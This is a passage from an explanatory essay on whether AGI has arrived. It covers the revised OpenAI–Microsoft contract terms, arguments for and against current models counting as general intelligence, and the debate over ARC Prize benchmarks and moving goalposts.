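Profits are easier to check than intelligence, but they measure something else. A company could make $100 billion from a fairly limited system if it had no competitors. If several companies sold equally good AGI, competition might keep all their profits low. The word "capable" also leaves some vagueness, because the companies could still argue about how much a system might earn.

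They changed the contract twice in six months:

| Period | Who would decide | What AGI would change |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI | Microsoft could lose access to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, with an independent panel of experts to verify its decision | Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue would end, but it would keep access to the models until 2032 |
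| Since April 2026 | nobody | nothing |

The panel reduced the conflict of interest, since OpenAI could gain by announcing AGI and Microsoft could gain by denying it. But the experts would still have needed a definition of AGI. Microsoft (2026) says that under the current terms, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", subject to a total cap. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying the company had given up exclusivity in return for certainty.

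OpenAI and Microsoft, with a great deal of money at stake, replaced AGI with a date in their contract. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) concludes that the concept now matters almost entirely as a story. The change is also a reason to read less into Brockman's remarks in September, when he welcomed people to the AGI era. His remarks had no consequences under the contract, whereas a year earlier an official announcement of AGI could have started a dispute worth billions of dollars.

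### The case that AGI is here

The Nature Comment, by four authors at the University of California, San Diego, gives the most careful argument. It defines general intelligence informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It points out that people have general intelligence even though they make mistakes and nobody is an expert in everything. Requiring a machine to be perfect, know every subject or make great discoveries would therefore be unfair, it argues, since most people would fail too. It concludes that current language models have general intelligence by the standard that people apply to one another.

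In five-minute Turing tests that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character.

Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, says in TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago’* that 99% of the time, AI gives him a better answer than almost any expert he could ask. This is evidence that models are very good at answering questions, but weaker evidence that they can do an expert's job, which also involves working out what the question is and dealing with the result.

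The best objection to the Nature argument is about learning. An ordinary person who starts a new job is much better at it after six months. The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested couldn't retain what they learned. In OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes and search its earlier work, which helps on long projects. But notes can hold only what somebody can write down, and much of what people learn at work is tacit.

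A defender of the Nature article could answer that people with severe amnesia are still intelligent. That is true, but few employers could give them a job that depends on remembering last week. So memory matters more if AGI means a machine that can replace workers than if it means a machine that can think.

### The case that it isn't

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticized neural networks for decades, calls language models "deeply flawed imitators". He thinks they benefit from the Eliza effect, the tendency to treat a program as if it had a human mind, which is named after a 1960s chatbot. He also says he has heard for 25 years that a little more data would solve the remaining problems next year.

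His complaint about forecasts is reasonable but doesn't show what today's systems can do. The Eliza effect is a good reason to distrust impressions from a conversation, but it can't explain a high score on ARC-AGI-3, where software counts the moves.

Marcus and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks for AI, to be judged at the end of 2027. They would count success at eight of them as strong evidence of AGI. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing a large program without bugs and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Marcus referred to these tasks when he answered Huang in September.

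A list like this is much better than a general denial, because people can check it. But several of the tasks are beyond almost everyone. A system that did eight of them would be more capable than most people, so failing the test wouldn't show that a system falls short of ordinary human intelligence.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models lack an understanding of the physical world, and that text is a poor way to acquire one. He compares them with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second, the child has received

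$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

of visual information. That is roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. He concludes that a system that learns only from text misses most of what a small child knows about objects and movement.

Astra's games are evidence against the strongest form of this view. ARC Prize found that Astra described unfamiliar games in a compact notation of its own, recording where objects were and how they affected each other, and used this to plan its moves. So a language model can build a working model of a simple world it has never seen. LeCun may still be right about kitchens, which are much more complex than a grid of coloured cells.

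### The case for dropping the term

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025) that an announcement of AGI would not help anyone decide what to do. They don't expect AI to have a moment like the United States' test of an atomic bomb, which was indisputable and had immediate military consequences. If AGI means a particular set of abilities, its economic effects may take decades to appear, and if it means large economic effects, people will recognize it only after they have happened.

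Sarma and colleagues give the example of a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, because the computer scientist is forecasting when a system will exist and the economist is forecasting when it will change the economy.

The launch of Astra supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. OpenAI restricted Astra's more advanced cybersecurity abilities because the model had reached the "Critical" level in the company's safety rules. That level describes what a model can do to computer systems, so OpenAI could impose the restrictions without deciding whether Astra was AGI.

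Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go further in *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025). They argue that the term makes researchers, companies and governments appear to be working towards the same thing when they want different things. Choosing what a machine should be able to do is partly a choice about what is valuable, they say, and calling the goal "general intelligence" makes that choice look purely scientific. They would prefer researchers to name more specific goals and let more people help choose them.

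A general term would be hard to do without, because governments have reason to ask what would happen if machines could do most intellectual work, and a list of benchmarks doesn't answer that. But a vague term can do harm here as well. Sarma and colleagues cite policy exercises from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with their definition of AGI. A planner who needs the term should at least define it in writing first.

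### Who is moving the goalposts?

People who believe that AGI has arrived often accuse those who disagree of moving the goalposts. Andreessen says that the Turing test was the standard for about sixty years, and that society barely noticed when ChatGPT easily passed it. Computer scientists have long complained that once a machine can do something, people stop calling it intelligence.

ARC Prize changes its tests openly. It has released three versions since 2019 and writes that the gap between AI and people is "definitionally a moving target". It was right to replace the first two, because it had evidence that systems could do well on them without the ability they were supposed to measure. For example, the winner of the first competition in 2020 solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations.

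More recently, ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on puzzles in which numbers stood for colours, without telling it which number meant which colour. In its reasoning, the model correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. It had probably seen many ARC puzzles in training, and perhaps practised on them, so its score was no longer good evidence that it could handle something new. This is a specific fault in the test and doesn't depend on how well Gemini scored.

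Rejecting a test is evasion if the only thing wrong with it is that a machine has passed. Someone who accepted the Turing test until 2022 and then decided that conversation proves nothing owes an explanation. But Ned Block objected to the test in 1981, long before any machine came close to passing, by imagining a machine that looked up its replies in a table. Critics who agreed with him in the 1980s are not changing their standard when they reject the test now.

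ARC Prize isn't being evasive either when it refuses to call Astra AGI, because it said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that beating the benchmark would not prove AGI. Its judgment of AI's general abilities is harder to defend. In April it wrote that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation leading to major innovations were "still well outside our reach". Five months later, it found that Astra learned new games in fewer moves than people. If it now makes major innovations the only test, it will be requiring something that very few people ever achieve.

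Believers in AGI also change its definition, usually to one that is easier to meet. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most valuable work. Huang's billion-dollar app was a much easier target. Earlier in 2026, Brockman said he was "70 to 80%" of the way to considering AGI achieved, and he expected it to be "jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and poor at others. That may accurately describe the systems OpenAI is building. But if a forecaster predicted AGI as the charter defines it, the arrival of an easier version doesn't make the forecast correct.

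ARC Prize says its next benchmarks may cover open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. For ARC-AGI-3, it invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco and kept only the games that at least two out of ten could finish. If it selects the new tasks the same way, a machine that fails them will still lack something ordinary people have. If it has to recruit scientists and inventors to find anyone who can pass, the benchmark will measure something beyond ordinary human intelligence.
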